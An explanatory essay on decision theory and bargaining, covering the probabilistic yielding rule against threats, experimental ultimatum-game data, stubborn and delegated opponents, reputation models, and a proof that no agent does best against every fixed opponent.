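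She has to yield even less often if threateners can't tell her from people who always yield. Arbital gives the example of responders who accept a $3 offer 70 per cent of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it 90 per cent of the time, the proposer averages more than $5 and does better offering everyone $3 than splitting the money evenly.

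In Chicken, if most drivers swerve 97 per cent of the time, threatening everyone becomes profitable once more than one driver in 21 always swerves. Even if half of all drivers always swerve, the rest can make threats unprofitable at a fairly small loss by swerving 94 per cent of the time. Their expected payoff from each threat then falls from about −4 to −7. All of them have to do this, because one driver's policy makes little difference to a threatener who can't recognise her.

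### Showing the policy and rolling the die

A threatener can't learn a yielding probability of 97 per cent by watching a few encounters. Someone who sees the agent face ten threats has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing her yield every time, and if she does, he will probably conclude that she always yields. So she has to reveal her policy, for example by letting him read her code or publishing her odds.

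*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial technology company who tried this by telling their boss in advance how likely they were to stay after the annual review. The chance was 100 per cent with the best rating, 90 per cent with an average one, 70 per cent with a below-average one and 50 per cent if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

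The employee didn't let the boss see the roll, because after a low number they would have wanted to look for another job before giving notice. They offered to fix the seed of a random number generator beforehand and publish a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint that would have exposed any later change, but the company thought this was unnecessary. The employee ran a risk analysis team, whose managers were used to thinking in probabilities. One commenter warned that in most other workplaces the approach would look like a nasty trick and colleagues would stop trusting the employee.

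The die also has to be unpredictable. If a threatener knows how it will land, he makes threats only when the roll will make the agent swerve. In Chicken, she would then get −1 in 97 per cent of encounters and 2 in the rest, for an average of −0.91. Against such an opponent, she would do better to refuse every time and get 2. The yielding rule is therefore meant for opponents who know how likely she is to swerve but cannot predict the roll.

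Even with a fair die, she must crash when the roll comes up that way. By then the other driver has thrown away his steering wheel, and she can survive by swerving. Schwarz and other critics of FDT would say she should swerve, just as they say a blackmail victim should pay once the letter has arrived. Randomising makes this situation rarer but doesn't answer their objection. If she would roll again whenever she disliked the result, an opponent who understands her will treat her as someone who always swerves.

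### Second offers

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. A commenter on Samin's post described how to exploit a responder who judges each offer separately. In the $10 game, the proposer first offers her $1, which she accepts with a probability of about 5/9. If she refuses, he offers $2, then $3, and so on up to $5. They always reach a deal, and she never gets more than the fair $5. On average, he gets about $8.33 and she gets about $1.67.

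The commenter suggested that after one refusal, she should reject every later offer that is less than fair. Samin replied that the proposer could still exploit her by offering $1 and then, if she refuses, $5, which would earn him about $7.20 on average.

The responder wrongly assumed that a refusal would leave the proposer with nothing. If he can still make a fair offer afterwards, a refusal leaves him with $5, so D equals F and the limit falls to zero. She should therefore reject every unfair first offer if she knows that he can make another.

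Samin recommends much the same. If the other player makes an offer before she has explained her policy, she should turn it down, explain the policy, and tell him that he won't get another chance if the die roll goes against him. Alternatively, she can bargain as usual, rejecting offers and making counteroffers, and roll the die only after he has made his best offer.

Both repairs require her to know which offer is final, and sometimes neither player can know. The commenter pointed out that someone might come back with a better offer for honest reasons, perhaps because his alternative fell through or he learned more about what the goods were worth. An agent who refuses to reopen talks will miss some good trades. If she does reopen them, others can pretend to have new information. Samin's advice doesn't solve this problem.

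This policy can also fail to deter a player who has other trading partners. Arbital compares the Ultimatum Game to a used-car sale in a town with one seller, who values the car at $5,000, and one buyer, who values it at $8,000. An equal split of the gain gives a price of $6,500. Suppose the seller demands $6,800 and the buyer accepts with a probability just under 5/6. That deters the seller if he has nobody else to sell to. But in a town full of such buyers, he will soon find one who pays $6,800, and he loses only a little time with each refusal. In his post, Yudkowsky therefore tells the agent to include the other player's alternatives when working out whether that player ends up worse off.

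### Choosing the fair point

The formula contains F, what the threatener would get without a threat, but gives no way to find it. In Chicken and the Ultimatum Game, symmetry suggests an answer. Most bargains aren't symmetrical, and utilities have no common scale on which to compare one person's gains with another's. The yielding probability can be calculated without such a scale, because doubling all the threatener's utilities, or adding a constant to them, leaves the fraction unchanged. But an equal division requires comparing the players' gains. Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem and assumed a "magical" solution that picks out the fair result. Samin says that humans might use their intuitive sense of fairness or the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution to what a group can achieve, and that other agents might use something quite different.

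A responder could also choose a self-serving fair point. If she decides her proper share is $7, she will accept an equal split with probability just under 3/5, and a proposer who takes her policy as given will offer her $7. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why anyone who publishes such a policy would be satisfied with half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of one's share. Another commenter calculated that the proposer would then offer two-thirds of the money. But the responder would accept this offer less than half the time and average about $3, which is worse than an equal split.

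That mistake is easy to correct, since she could accept two-thirds every time and hardly ever accept less. She holds back because the proposer may have his own yielding rule and treat her demand for $7 as unfair. He would then agree to it with a probability just under 5/7, and she would average less than $5. She therefore has a reason to be moderate only if she expects to meet people who resist excessive demands. When two such people sincerely disagree about what is fair, some of their deals will fail.

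### How people respond to low offers

People do reject low offers more often than moderate ones. Arbital reports acceptance rates from an unnamed paper, and the figures match the second experiment in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). The researchers showed 306 California undergraduates 20 offers from a $10 pot, four at each level from $1 to $5, and told them that some randomly chosen participants would be paid according to their decisions. The students also took a 17-question test of cognitive reflection, the ability to override an intuitive wrong answer. The "reflective" column in the table covers the 96 students who got at least five questions right. Its rates are approximate because Arbital read them off a graph.

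| Offer | Limit under the yielding rule | All students accept | Proposer's average | Reflective students accept | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

The whole group comes close to the rule at $4, but students rejected lower offers far more often than it requires. Arbital observes that their rejections seem to leave the proposer with about as much, on average, as he offered them, and suggests that this harshness may make sense if some of the other responders are doves. The reflective students depart from the rule in the opposite direction at $4, accepting so often that a proposer would have gained by offering them $4 instead of $5.

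Acceptance fell even more steeply in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, where people accepted 98 per cent of equal splits, 45 per cent of offers of three-tenths, 17 per cent of offers of two-tenths and 11 per cent of offers of one-tenth. Ideas of fairness also differ between populations. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kenyan farmers were less willing than the other group tested to accept low offers, and almost half of the farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent.

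Individual people also don't seem to randomise much. If every student in Calvillo and Burgeno's experiment had accepted each $1 offer with a 20 per cent chance, their acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. If a fifth of them had always accepted and the rest had always refused, it would have been 0.40. It was actually 0.38, so most students must have treated all four $1 offers alike. They were therefore not following the yielding rule, although a proposer who meets a stranger faces the same odds either way.

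Another of Arbital's examples fits the theory better. Arbital cites Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that people are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. Rejecting the offer can't make such a proposer more generous, so accepting it resembles swerving for a natural boulder. We would also expect this result if people reject low offers because meanness angers them, since they would see no meanness in a proposer who had no choice.

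### The missing derivation

Nobody has derived the yielding rule from FDT, UDT or any other formal logical decision theory. Arbital presents it as an informal suggestion that Yudkowsky made in private discussion. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the 2013 proposal. Each player starts with a set of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited. Roughly, she must have an acceptable response to whatever the others do. The post proves that at least one outcome is then acceptable to everyone, and it selects one that the players can't improve on without leaving the acceptable outcomes. But it takes each player's set as given, and a player may consider it fair to exploit others.

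A UDT agent would follow the yielding rule under some extra assumptions. Suppose F is already settled, and the threatener knows exactly how likely she is to yield and threatens her only if he expects to gain, apart from a small chance of a threat by mistake. Every probability of yielding below the limit deters him equally well, but higher ones leave her better off when he threatens by mistake. Her best policy is therefore to yield with a probability just under the limit.

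However, an opponent who adjusts to her policy this reliably will also give her more than a fair share. Arbital's example is a CDT proposer who foresees that an LDT responder will reject anything below $9, and so offers her $9. The yielding rule would have her accept $5 from him, so it isn't her best policy against him. Settling for a fair share makes sense only if the proposer may be choosing his policy the same way she chooses hers, and then she can no longer assume that he will adjust to it.

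## Choosing when natural and strategic boulders look alike

If LDT agents swerve for natural boulders and resist strategic ones, a driver can gain by passing for a natural boulder. In Chicken, he gets a payoff of 2 from the coin toss but 5 if an LDT agent believes his brakes have failed. He could fake the failure, or give the wheel to someone who has no authority to give way. He could also make a habit of never thinking about other drivers, so that his actions don't depend on predicting theirs.

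Samin replied to this worry that an agent can simply avoid any way of making decisions that encourages people to turn into boulders. This is easy when the agent knows which boulders used to be people, but an agent who can't tell needs a single policy for all of them. Resisting the strategic boulders then means sometimes crashing into the natural ones.

### Delegates and other disguises

Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a man who really is obstinate. In his example, a man at the door threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

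A negotiator who can't seem impossible to reason with can send someone else. He can use a messenger who can't be reached until the deadline has passed, so that nobody can change the messenger's instructions, or he can pick a delegate with different incentives. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than its customer can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

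One participant in a forum discussion of delegation doubted that it could work against agents with a finished logical decision theory. The participant argued that a seller who sends a cashier with no power to haggle has the same policy as a seller who never haggles, so buyers should respond to both the same way. Others replied that a buyer can more easily believe that a cashier won't exceed his authority than that an owner will keep an oath not to haggle. Even source code is doubtful evidence, since a program can pass every test, display innocent code on request, and do something else when it matters.

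The objection seems right about a buyer who already knows the seller's policy, and the replies are right that she usually doesn't. Delegation also hides the seller's reasons from her. A chain store has ordinary reasons to stop cashiers from setting prices, such as the risk that they will give friends discounts. The customer can't tell which rules the chain needed anyway and which it added because customers give up when they meet a cashier who can't help them. Schelling remarked that an observer can rarely tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

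The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, thinks such systems might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. An audit would show what a subagent must do, but not whether the system that sent it chose those instructions because it expected the other side to give in.

The driver who never thinks about others is harder to classify. If he throws away his steering wheel without forecasting anything, the agent's policy can't have influenced him, and she should swerve. But he may have given up forecasting because he noticed that thoughtless drivers get their way. In that case he did make one forecast, about how people treat drivers like him, and her policy may have affected that forecast.

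### Whoever gains from the rock

Another commenter on Samin's post thought there was no puzzle, because either some agent stands to gain if she gives way or none does. Someone who turns himself into a rock for one encounter and benefits afterwards is still an agent, and if he sends a minion, she is playing against the sender. Any uncertainty about who is behind the rock is part of the game. Opponents may deceive her about it, but the commenter regarded that as a problem for every decision theory.

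This is a fair defence of LDT, since no theory can guarantee that an agent's information is true. But asking who gains doesn't always tell her what to do. A garage owner earns money whenever a rockfall sends a car into the ditch, but he doesn't cause the rockfalls. If drivers stopped swerving, he would lose business and just as many rocks would fall. She faces a strategic threat only if someone would have held the rock back had he expected her to refuse to swerve.

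Suppose an agent gets a demand from a sender she can't identify. The case for refusing doesn't depend on who he is, because an anonymous blackmailer who has studied her is as easy to deter as one she can identify. But she doesn't know what he stands to gain or lose, which she needs in order to calculate the probability with which she should yield. She also doesn't know whether he chose her in particular or wrote to 10,000 addresses at once. If he wrote to all of them, her policy made almost no difference to whether she got the letter.

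A different difficulty arises when the sender of a threat is dead. Suppose a landowner built a gate that drops a stone on any cart whose driver doesn't put a coin in the box. He died a century ago, and his heirs collect the coins but can't disarm the gate, so the people who profit from the threat didn't decide to make it. An FDT agent ignores the heirs and considers how the landowner predicted drivers would respond. If he had somehow simulated her, as the dead predictor did in MacAskill's Bomb, she would have a reason to refuse. If he only counted how many carters of his own day would pay, she should put in the coin. She would also have a reason to refuse if the heirs had to rearm the gate every spring and did so only while it earned money, because refusing would then lead to fewer stones in future.

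The commenter also considered an agent whose only goal is to make her accept a fixed loss, and who permanently disables itself to do so. If nobody sent it, the commenter wrote, she lives in a hostile universe and should treat nature as an adversary. That doesn't follow, because a universe where the same boulders arrive regardless of her policy doesn't adjust to resistance as an adversary might.

The reply about the real player works least well when nobody planned the stubbornness. Suppose a boy's parents gave in whenever he screamed, and he grew up into a man who never backs down on a narrow road. He gains when the agent swerves, and she can see who he is, so he is the real player by the commenter's test. But he wouldn't act differently if he expected her to refuse. He might have turned out differently if his parents had refused him more often, but they weren't basing their choices on a prediction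 of what she would do. Like a stranger whose rage evolved because it was advantageous, he counts as a strategic boulder, but she should swerve for him unless he is still learning.

Selection among adults works similarly. If stubborn drivers do well and others copy them, each refusal makes stubbornness slightly less rewarding, so her policy affects how many stubborn drivers she meets later. But with a million drivers on the road, her refusal barely changes that number, while she suffers the full harm of each crash.

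### A mixture of boulders

An agent who can't tell where a boulder came from can still work out which policy is best for the mixture of opponents she faces. Suppose a share n of them are natural boulders. The others can observe her policy. They throw away their steering wheels if they gain by it, and otherwise accept the coin toss.

If she always swerves, all the others threaten her, and she gets −1 from every encounter. If she swerves 97 per cent of the time, which is just below the limit set by the yielding rule, none of them threatens her. She then gets 2 from each of them and averages −3.97 against natural boulders:

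EU(swerve 97%) = −3.97n + 2(1 − n) = 2 − 5.97n

If she never swerves, she deters the others equally well, but every natural boulder costs her 100:

EU(never swerve) = −100n + 2(1 − n) = 2 − 102n

| Share n of natural boulders | Always swerve | Swerve 97% | Never swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| 3% | −1 | 1.82 | −1.06 |
| 10% | −1 | 1.40 | −8.20 |
| 30% | −1 | 0.21 | −28.60 |
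| 50% | −1 | −0.99 | −49.00 |
| 70% | −1 | −2.18 | −69.40 |

Swerving 97 per cent of the time is better than always swerving when n is below about 0.50. Never swerving is better than always swerving only when n is below about 0.03, and it is worse than swerving 97 per cent of the time if any boulders are natural. An agent who is unsure which kind of boulder she faces therefore has a much stronger case for swerving with a calculated probability than for never swerving.

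If she could recognise natural boulders, she would swerve only for those, and her average payoff per encounter would be 2 − 3n. Being unable to recognise them lowers that average by at most about 1.5, when n is near a half, and by only 0.30 when n is 10 per cent.

These thresholds depend on how bad a crash is for her. If her payoff from a crash were −10,000 instead of −100, and the other driver's payoffs stayed the same, she would still deter him best by swerving about 97 per cent of the time. But with that policy she would average about −301 against natural boulders, and she would do better to swerve every time if they made up more than 1 per cent of her opponents.

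If the driver's policy of swerving 97 per cent of the time works, the other drivers leave their steering wheels on, and every boulder she sees is natural. She could then infer that the boulder in front of her is natural and that she ought to swerve. But if she always swerved for this reason, the threats would return. She can therefore keep deterring them only if she sometimes crashes into a boulder that she has excellent reason to think is natural. A UDT agent does this because she chose her policy before seeing the boulder. An FDT agent swerves if she includes the inference in her model of the situation and the model has no arrow from her decision to the boulder.

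### Opponents whom no policy deters

A fanatic who drives straight at everyone belongs in n, because he comes at her whatever her policy is and her payoffs are the same as with a rock. The driver who watched a thousand ordinary motorists and the man whose parents gave in to his screaming belong in n for the same reason. A fanatic doesn't belong in n if someone sent him because she was likely to yield, since her policy can deter the sender.

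This can change the answer. If one opponent in ten has lost his brakes and all the others can observe her policy, she should swerve 97 per cent of the time. If another 15 per cent are fanatics and 30 per cent throw away their wheels without being able to observe anything about her, n rises to 0.55 and she should always swerve, even though most of the boulders she would meet are strategic. For any other policy to be better when one opponent in ten is a natural boulder, at least 55 per cent of the rest must be both able to see her policy and willing to respond to it.

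Samin described a world in which some agents can turn into charging animals. A target who can't tell them from real animals can sometimes avoid the problem by shooting the animal with a tranquilliser. Similarly, a barrier across the road or a radio link to the other driver's brakes would spare a driver the choice between swerving and crashing. Few people threatened by a boulder have such a device.

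### Signals that opponents can copy

Suppose failing brakes always give off smoke. If nobody could fake smoke, she would swerve whenever she saw it and refuse otherwise, which gives her the full 2 − 3n. But if a driver can fake smoke and doing so lowers his payoff by k, he gets 5 − k from an agent who always swerves for smoke, compared with 2 from the coin toss, so he will fake it whenever k is less than 3.

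To discourage him, she has to swerve for smoke almost always, but not every time. The yielding rule now has to account for what he spends on smoke, so she should swerve with a probability just under (102 + k) / 105.

| Cost of faking smoke | She swerves for smoke just under | Her average against natural boulders | Better than always swerving while n is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | −3.83 | 0.51 |
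| 1 | 98.1% | −2.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 99.0% | −1.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 or more | 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The easier the signal is to fake, the less useful it is. If faking smoke takes no effort, she does about as well as she did without a signal, with a small difference because she now uses the exact limit instead of 97 per cent. She can also lose by trusting the absence of smoke too much. If a tenth of real brake failures gave off no smoke and nobody could fake smoke, refusing to swerve for any smokeless car would lower her average against natural boulders to −10.90, while swerving for smokeless cars 97 per cent of the time would lower it only to about −1.30.

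Many of the disguises that matter in practice are easy to adopt. Anyone can shout like a fanatic. A chain store that already limits what its cashiers can do spends nothing extra to look inflexible, and may even save money. A driver who wrecks his own brakes gives up a good deal, but he also becomes unable to stop, as he was pretending to be.

### Bargainers who imitate the stubborn

Economists have studied the incentive to pass for a stubborn opponent in much more detail than the LDT literature has. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players dividing a sum of 1. Each player has some probability, possibly very small, of being a stubborn type who always demands a particular share and rejects anything less. Rational players can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand. If the two demands total more than 1, one player has to give way.

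A player who stops pretending to be stubborn has effectively conceded. His opponent now knows that he is rational, but he still doesn't know whether she is, so she has no reason to stop pretending when he will soon give in. Abreu and Gul took this point from Roger Myerson, who had shown that when only one side might be stubborn and offers come quickly, the other side agrees to the stubborn demand almost at once, however unlikely stubbornness is. When both sides might be stubborn, the players are in a war of attrition, each hoping the other will give up first.

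Let α₁ and α₂ be the two demands, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which the players discount the future. In equilibrium, player 1 gives way at the constant rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1)

and player 2 at the corresponding rate. This keeps player 2 indifferent between conceding and waiting. If he concedes, he gets 1 − α₁, so each moment of waiting costs him r₂(1 − α₁). If player 1 concedes first, he gains α₁ + α₂ − 1.

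For example, suppose both players demand 60 per cent of the money, both discount the future by 10 per cent a month, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. Each then gives way at a rate of 20 per cent a month, and after about 23 months anyone still holding out must be stubborn. A rational player expects 40 per cent, the same as he would get by conceding on the first day, and the remaining 20 per cent is lost to delay.

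A small difference in reputation has a large effect. If player 1 has a 4 per cent chance of being stubborn and player 2 still has a 1 per cent chance, player 2 concedes immediately 75 per cent of the time. Player 1's expected share rises to 0.55, although she is almost certainly bluffing. Abreu and Gul proved that the equilibrium outcome is unique and that, once offers are frequent, it doesn't depend on who makes them when. If stubbornness becomes very rare on both sides at a similar rate and players can imitate a wide range of demands, the delay disappears and the more patient player gets the larger share.

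Participants in the LDT discussion assert that opponents will want to look like stones. Abreu and Gul derive how many rational players imitate each stubborn type, how long they keep it up and how much everyone loses as a result. They also show that imitation makes a demand weaker evidence of stubbornness. If 1 per cent of players are stubborn and a tenth of the rational ones make the same demand, someone who makes it has about a 9 per cent chance of being stubborn. If all the rational ones make it, the chance falls back to 1 per cent. The agent in Chicken had to take n as given, but here the players' own choices determine how much a demand reveals.

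In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types. The human subjects imitated these types, broadly as the theory predicts.

Abreu and Gul's players aren't LDT agents, though. They reconsider at every moment and give way once they are sure that the opponent never will. An LDT agent who could prove that she would always insist on half would count as a stubborn type in this model, and rational opponents would concede to her at once. Against a truly stubborn opponent who demanded more than half, she would get nothing. She could use the model to work out what she would gain from rational opponents who could see that she would always insist on half, but not to decide whether to become such an agent.

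The model also doesn't depend on why a stubborn player is stubborn. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, asked why such players exist. They showed that if being rational lowers a player's payoff, perhaps very slightly, because it takes more sophistication, then an evolutionarily stable population must contain players who follow fixed rules. A wholly rational population would be unstable because someone who simply demanded the share that rational players usually agree on would bargain equally well and avoid that loss. In the working paper of the same title, stable populations range from those that agree immediately to those that waste the whole sum. An agent in such a population can't expect refusals to remove fixed opponents altogether, so she has to allow for some in n.

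The result depends on how one counts the effort of thinking. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds players who simply commit to an action to an older evolutionary model, and finds that the previously stable rational strategies are no longer the only stable ones. The older model's predictions hold again once rational players can economise on complexity across many different decisions.

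Selection can also favour stubbornness that benefits other people. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006) studies a social dilemma in which some players have a taste for revenge, and finds two long-run equilibria. In one, only the players without that taste survive, and nobody gains from cooperating. In the other, both kinds survive and both gain. A vengeful player's taste for revenge is fixed because others respond to it, but an agent who resisted him on principle could destroy an arrangement that was good for her.

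Suppose a seller knows that a buyer values a car at $8,000. He can hire an agent who earns a fee only if the car sells for that price, so the agent gains nothing by accepting less. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let both sides hire delegates under contracts that everyone can see. They showed that every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without harming another, can become the unique equilibrium of the delegation game.

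Delegation therefore doesn't always favour the side that sends the most inflexible delegate, because visible contracts can also support an even division. The theorem requires each side to know the other's contract, but a customer usually doesn't know the cashier's. It also doesn't determine which of the many efficient outcomes the players will reach, and the yielding rule selects one only by assuming a fair point.

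## Whether any agent can do well against every fixed opponent

An agent who could always tell natural boulders from strategic ones, and who swerved for the natural ones and resisted the rest, would still do worse in some games than a rock would in her place. Christopher King proved this in a November 2024 forum post, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, and his proof isn't specific to LDT.

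### The symmetrical ultimatum game

The proof uses a version of the Ultimatum Game in which both players have the same role. Each player names a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the two numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount she named. Otherwise, both get nothing. The best response to a player who names $3 is to name $7, and any two numbers that add up to exactly $10 form an equilibrium.

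As in the ordinary Ultimatum Game, an LDT agent gets $9 from a CDT agent who can predict her. But she can average at most $5 against her own copy, because the two get at most $10 between them and reason identically. King points out that this limit holds however the unfinished details of LDT turn out.

If one of the seats holds a rock with $9 painted on it, and nobody put it there to get money out of anyone, the LDT agent treats it as a natural boulder. She names $1, since she would get nothing by naming more. The rock gets $9, while another LDT agent in the same seat would average at most $5.

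The table gives the average payoff of the player in each row against the opponent in each column, assuming that all the rocks are natural and that two LDT agents split the money evenly.

| Player | Against an LDT agent | Against a $9 rock | Against a $5 rock | Against a $1 rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDT agent | $5 | $1 | $5 | $9 |
| $9 rock | $9 | $0 | $0 | $9 |
| $5 rock | $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
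| $1 rock | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Against any of the rocks, no player does better than the LDT agent. She falls behind only when her opponent is another LDT agent.

### The proof for any agent

Take any agent X, following any decision theory or none. There are two possibilities:

- X always names $1 against the $9 rock. Then consider the game in which the opponent is X. In that game X averages at most $5, because it is playing its own copy, but the $9 rock gets $9.
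- X sometimes names more than $1 against the $9 rock. Then consider the game in which the opponent is the $9 rock. X gets nothing whenever it names more than $1, so it averages less than $1, but a rock marked $1 gets $1 every time.

Either way, there is a game in which another agent does better than X. The proof holds even if X isn't clever and doesn't know who it is playing. For example, an agent that always names $5 does well against its copy but gets nothing against the $9 rock. An agent that always names $1 gets only $1 against its copy, while the $9 rock would get $9 against that copy.

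A commenter suggested that the yielding rule had already solved the problem. King replied that the second half of the proof covers this. An agent who names $1 with a probability just under 5/9 averages less than a dollar against the $9 rock, while a rock marked $1 would get the whole dollar. If she yields with any probability between 5/9 and 1, she does worse than the $9 rock in one game and worse than the $1 rock in the other.

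The same argument works in Chicken. If an agent always swerves for a natural boulder, an equally immovable player gets 5 against her, while two copies of her can average at most 2 each. If she sometimes goes straight at the boulder, she averages less than the −1 she would get by always swerving. The argument works only in games where an immovable player gets more against an opponent who gives way than each of two copies of an agent can get against the other. It fails for the choice of which side of the road to drive on, because two copies with the same fixed habit both get what they want.

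Another commenter thought this was just a "no free lunch" theorem. For any computable decision procedure, someone can construct an environment that predicts its output and responds in the most damaging way. King accepted the label, but the proof is less contrived than that comparison suggests. Its two opponents are a rock, which predicts nothing, and X itself, and neither is designed to harm X.

### Choosing to become the rock

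Someone who reads the proof might decide to name $9 in every game from now on, or build a robot that does. An LDT agent would refuse both the player and the robot as strategic boulders. In King's words, "Only a truly natural $9 rock can win." One commenter applied the point to AI designers. If they made their system a $9 rock because the rock does well, they would gain nothing against an opponent using the yielding rule.

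This undermines what King thinks many people expected of LDT, that an LDT agent would never regret her decision theory because she could imitate any kind of agent that did better. Here the opponent is also an LDT agent, and it knows that she didn't have to name $9. It can punish her for imitating the rock, binding herself to do what the rock does, or even rewriting her own code to that effect. She would have done better if she had always been a natural $9 rock, but no decision of hers can make that true.

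Natural rocks can keep this advantage even when they are common. Let m be the share of players who are natural $9 rocks, and suppose the others are LDT agents who split evenly with each other. An LDT agent then averages 5 − 4m dollars per game and a rock averages 9 − 9m, so the rocks earn more while they make up less than 80 per cent of the players. If people noticed this and began copying the rocks, the copies would be strategic boulders. The LDT agents would then have a reason to stop giving way to the copies, provided that refusing discouraged the copying.

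### What the rock has won

King concludes that the $9 rock is "more rational" than LDT in the game against an LDT agent. That follows only if rationality means winning, an idea Yudkowsky defended in a 2008 post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He argued that we should work out which decisions are reasonable by looking at which agents end up with the most money, rather than deciding what is reasonable first and then asking whether reasonable people end up with money.

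One commenter objected that a rock can't be more rational than anyone, because it has no preferences and gains nothing from $9. That is true of rocks, but the proof also works with a woman who names $9 in every such game because nine is her lucky number. She wants the money and can spend it, and she didn't pick up the habit because it pays. Nobody sent her, so the reply that the real opponent is whoever painted the rock doesn't apply. An LDT agent who knew all this would name $1.

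Another commenter rightly said that an agent should be compared with other agents in its place, but complained that the proof seemed to require it to do as well as its opponent. Even the $9 rock gets nothing against another $9 rock. The proof does compare agents in the same place. When the opponent is X, it compares what X would get with what the $9 rock would get. When the opponent is the $9 rock, it compares X with the $1 rock, so it doesn't matter that the $9 rock would do badly there.

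A third objection was that one might as well call it rational to buy a lottery ticket because it won. King answered that the LDT agent knows what the game is and who her opponent is, so luck isn't the explanation. The objection still has some force against the phrase "more rational", because the $9 rock does badly against the $5 rock and so isn't good at this game in general. The proof shows that some rival beats X somewhere, but which rival does so depends on X, and each of these rivals does badly elsewhere.

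Yudkowsky's 2008 post also contains a narrower standard, which LDT seems to meet. He says a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". He quotes a passage by the philosopher James Joyce about Rachel, a causal decision theorist who takes an extra $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who leaves it and is rich. Rachel admits she would like to be the type of person Irene is, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky disagrees because the predictor rewards everyone who leaves the $1,000, whatever their reasons, so Rachel could have done what Irene did.

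An LDT agent who gets $5 from her copy could say about the $9 rock roughly what Rachel says about Irene, and she would have a better case. If she named $9, her copy would name $9 too and they would both get nothing. So she can envy the rock only for how it came to be there, not for its choice. That is more like envying someone's genes, which Yudkowsky allows.

### Fair problems

The most serious objection is that the game against an LDT agent is not a fair test. In *Fair problem class* (2017), Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on the algorithm that produces them. A game that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. It would be unfair if it paid $10 to an agent who chose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet, but nothing to an agent who chose X because she wanted the money, since two agents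 who made the same choice would get different amounts.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded in their paper on FDT that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. They claimed that FDT does better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, which they defined informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They said they had been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

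A commenter argued that King's game fails this test. An LDT agent gives $9 to a natural rock but not to a player who chose to imitate one, although both name the same number. The payoff therefore depends on how a player came to name $9. The commenter offered a simpler game of the same kind, which pays $0 to anyone who has ever followed LDT and $100 to everyone else.

The objection is correct about the game against an LDT agent, but it doesn't apply to the game against the $9 rock, where the payoff depends only on the number a player names. It also doesn't defend a CDT agent who always names whatever brings the total to $10. The game against this CDT agent is fair, because anyone who predictably names $9 gets $9, whatever their reason for naming it. The CDT agent averages at most $5 when he plays against a copy of himself, while an LDT agent gets $9 against him.

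King replied that if playing against an LDT agent is not a fair problem, then LDT should not count as a "fair agent" either. King compared calling LDT the best theory for fair problems to calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises. King suggested comparing only agents that are also permitted as opponents. The proof then holds again for every agent in the comparison. King added that someone who means to follow a theory can reasonably expect to meet other people who follow it.

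This reply shows that an agent who does best in every fair problem must name $1 against a natural $9 rock, because that game is fair. But she can't give way to everyone whose policy is to name $9, because then the game against her would also be fair, and the rock would do better in it than she would. So she must treat two opponents with the same policy differently, depending on where the policy came from. LDT agents do exactly this, so the proof doesn't apply to them. But the claim that LDT is best in fair problems then doesn't cover games against LDT agents, and it leaves out more games as more people adopt LDT.

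The commenter who raised the objection agreed that playing one's own copy is a reasonable problem. In that problem, $9 rocks get nothing and LDT agents probably get $5. The opponent changes along with the player, whereas King fixes the opponent and asks who does best against it. Someone deciding which theory to adopt has reason to care how she does against her copies, since they will adopt whatever she adopts and she can't become a natural rock. But doing well against copies doesn't show that an LDT agent could never wish she had been something else.

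The definition of fairness also has a problem. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think this agent should be compared with a CDT agent facing a punisher who keeps a copy of the CDT agent instead, but they don't know how to convert one problem into the other in a principled and general way.

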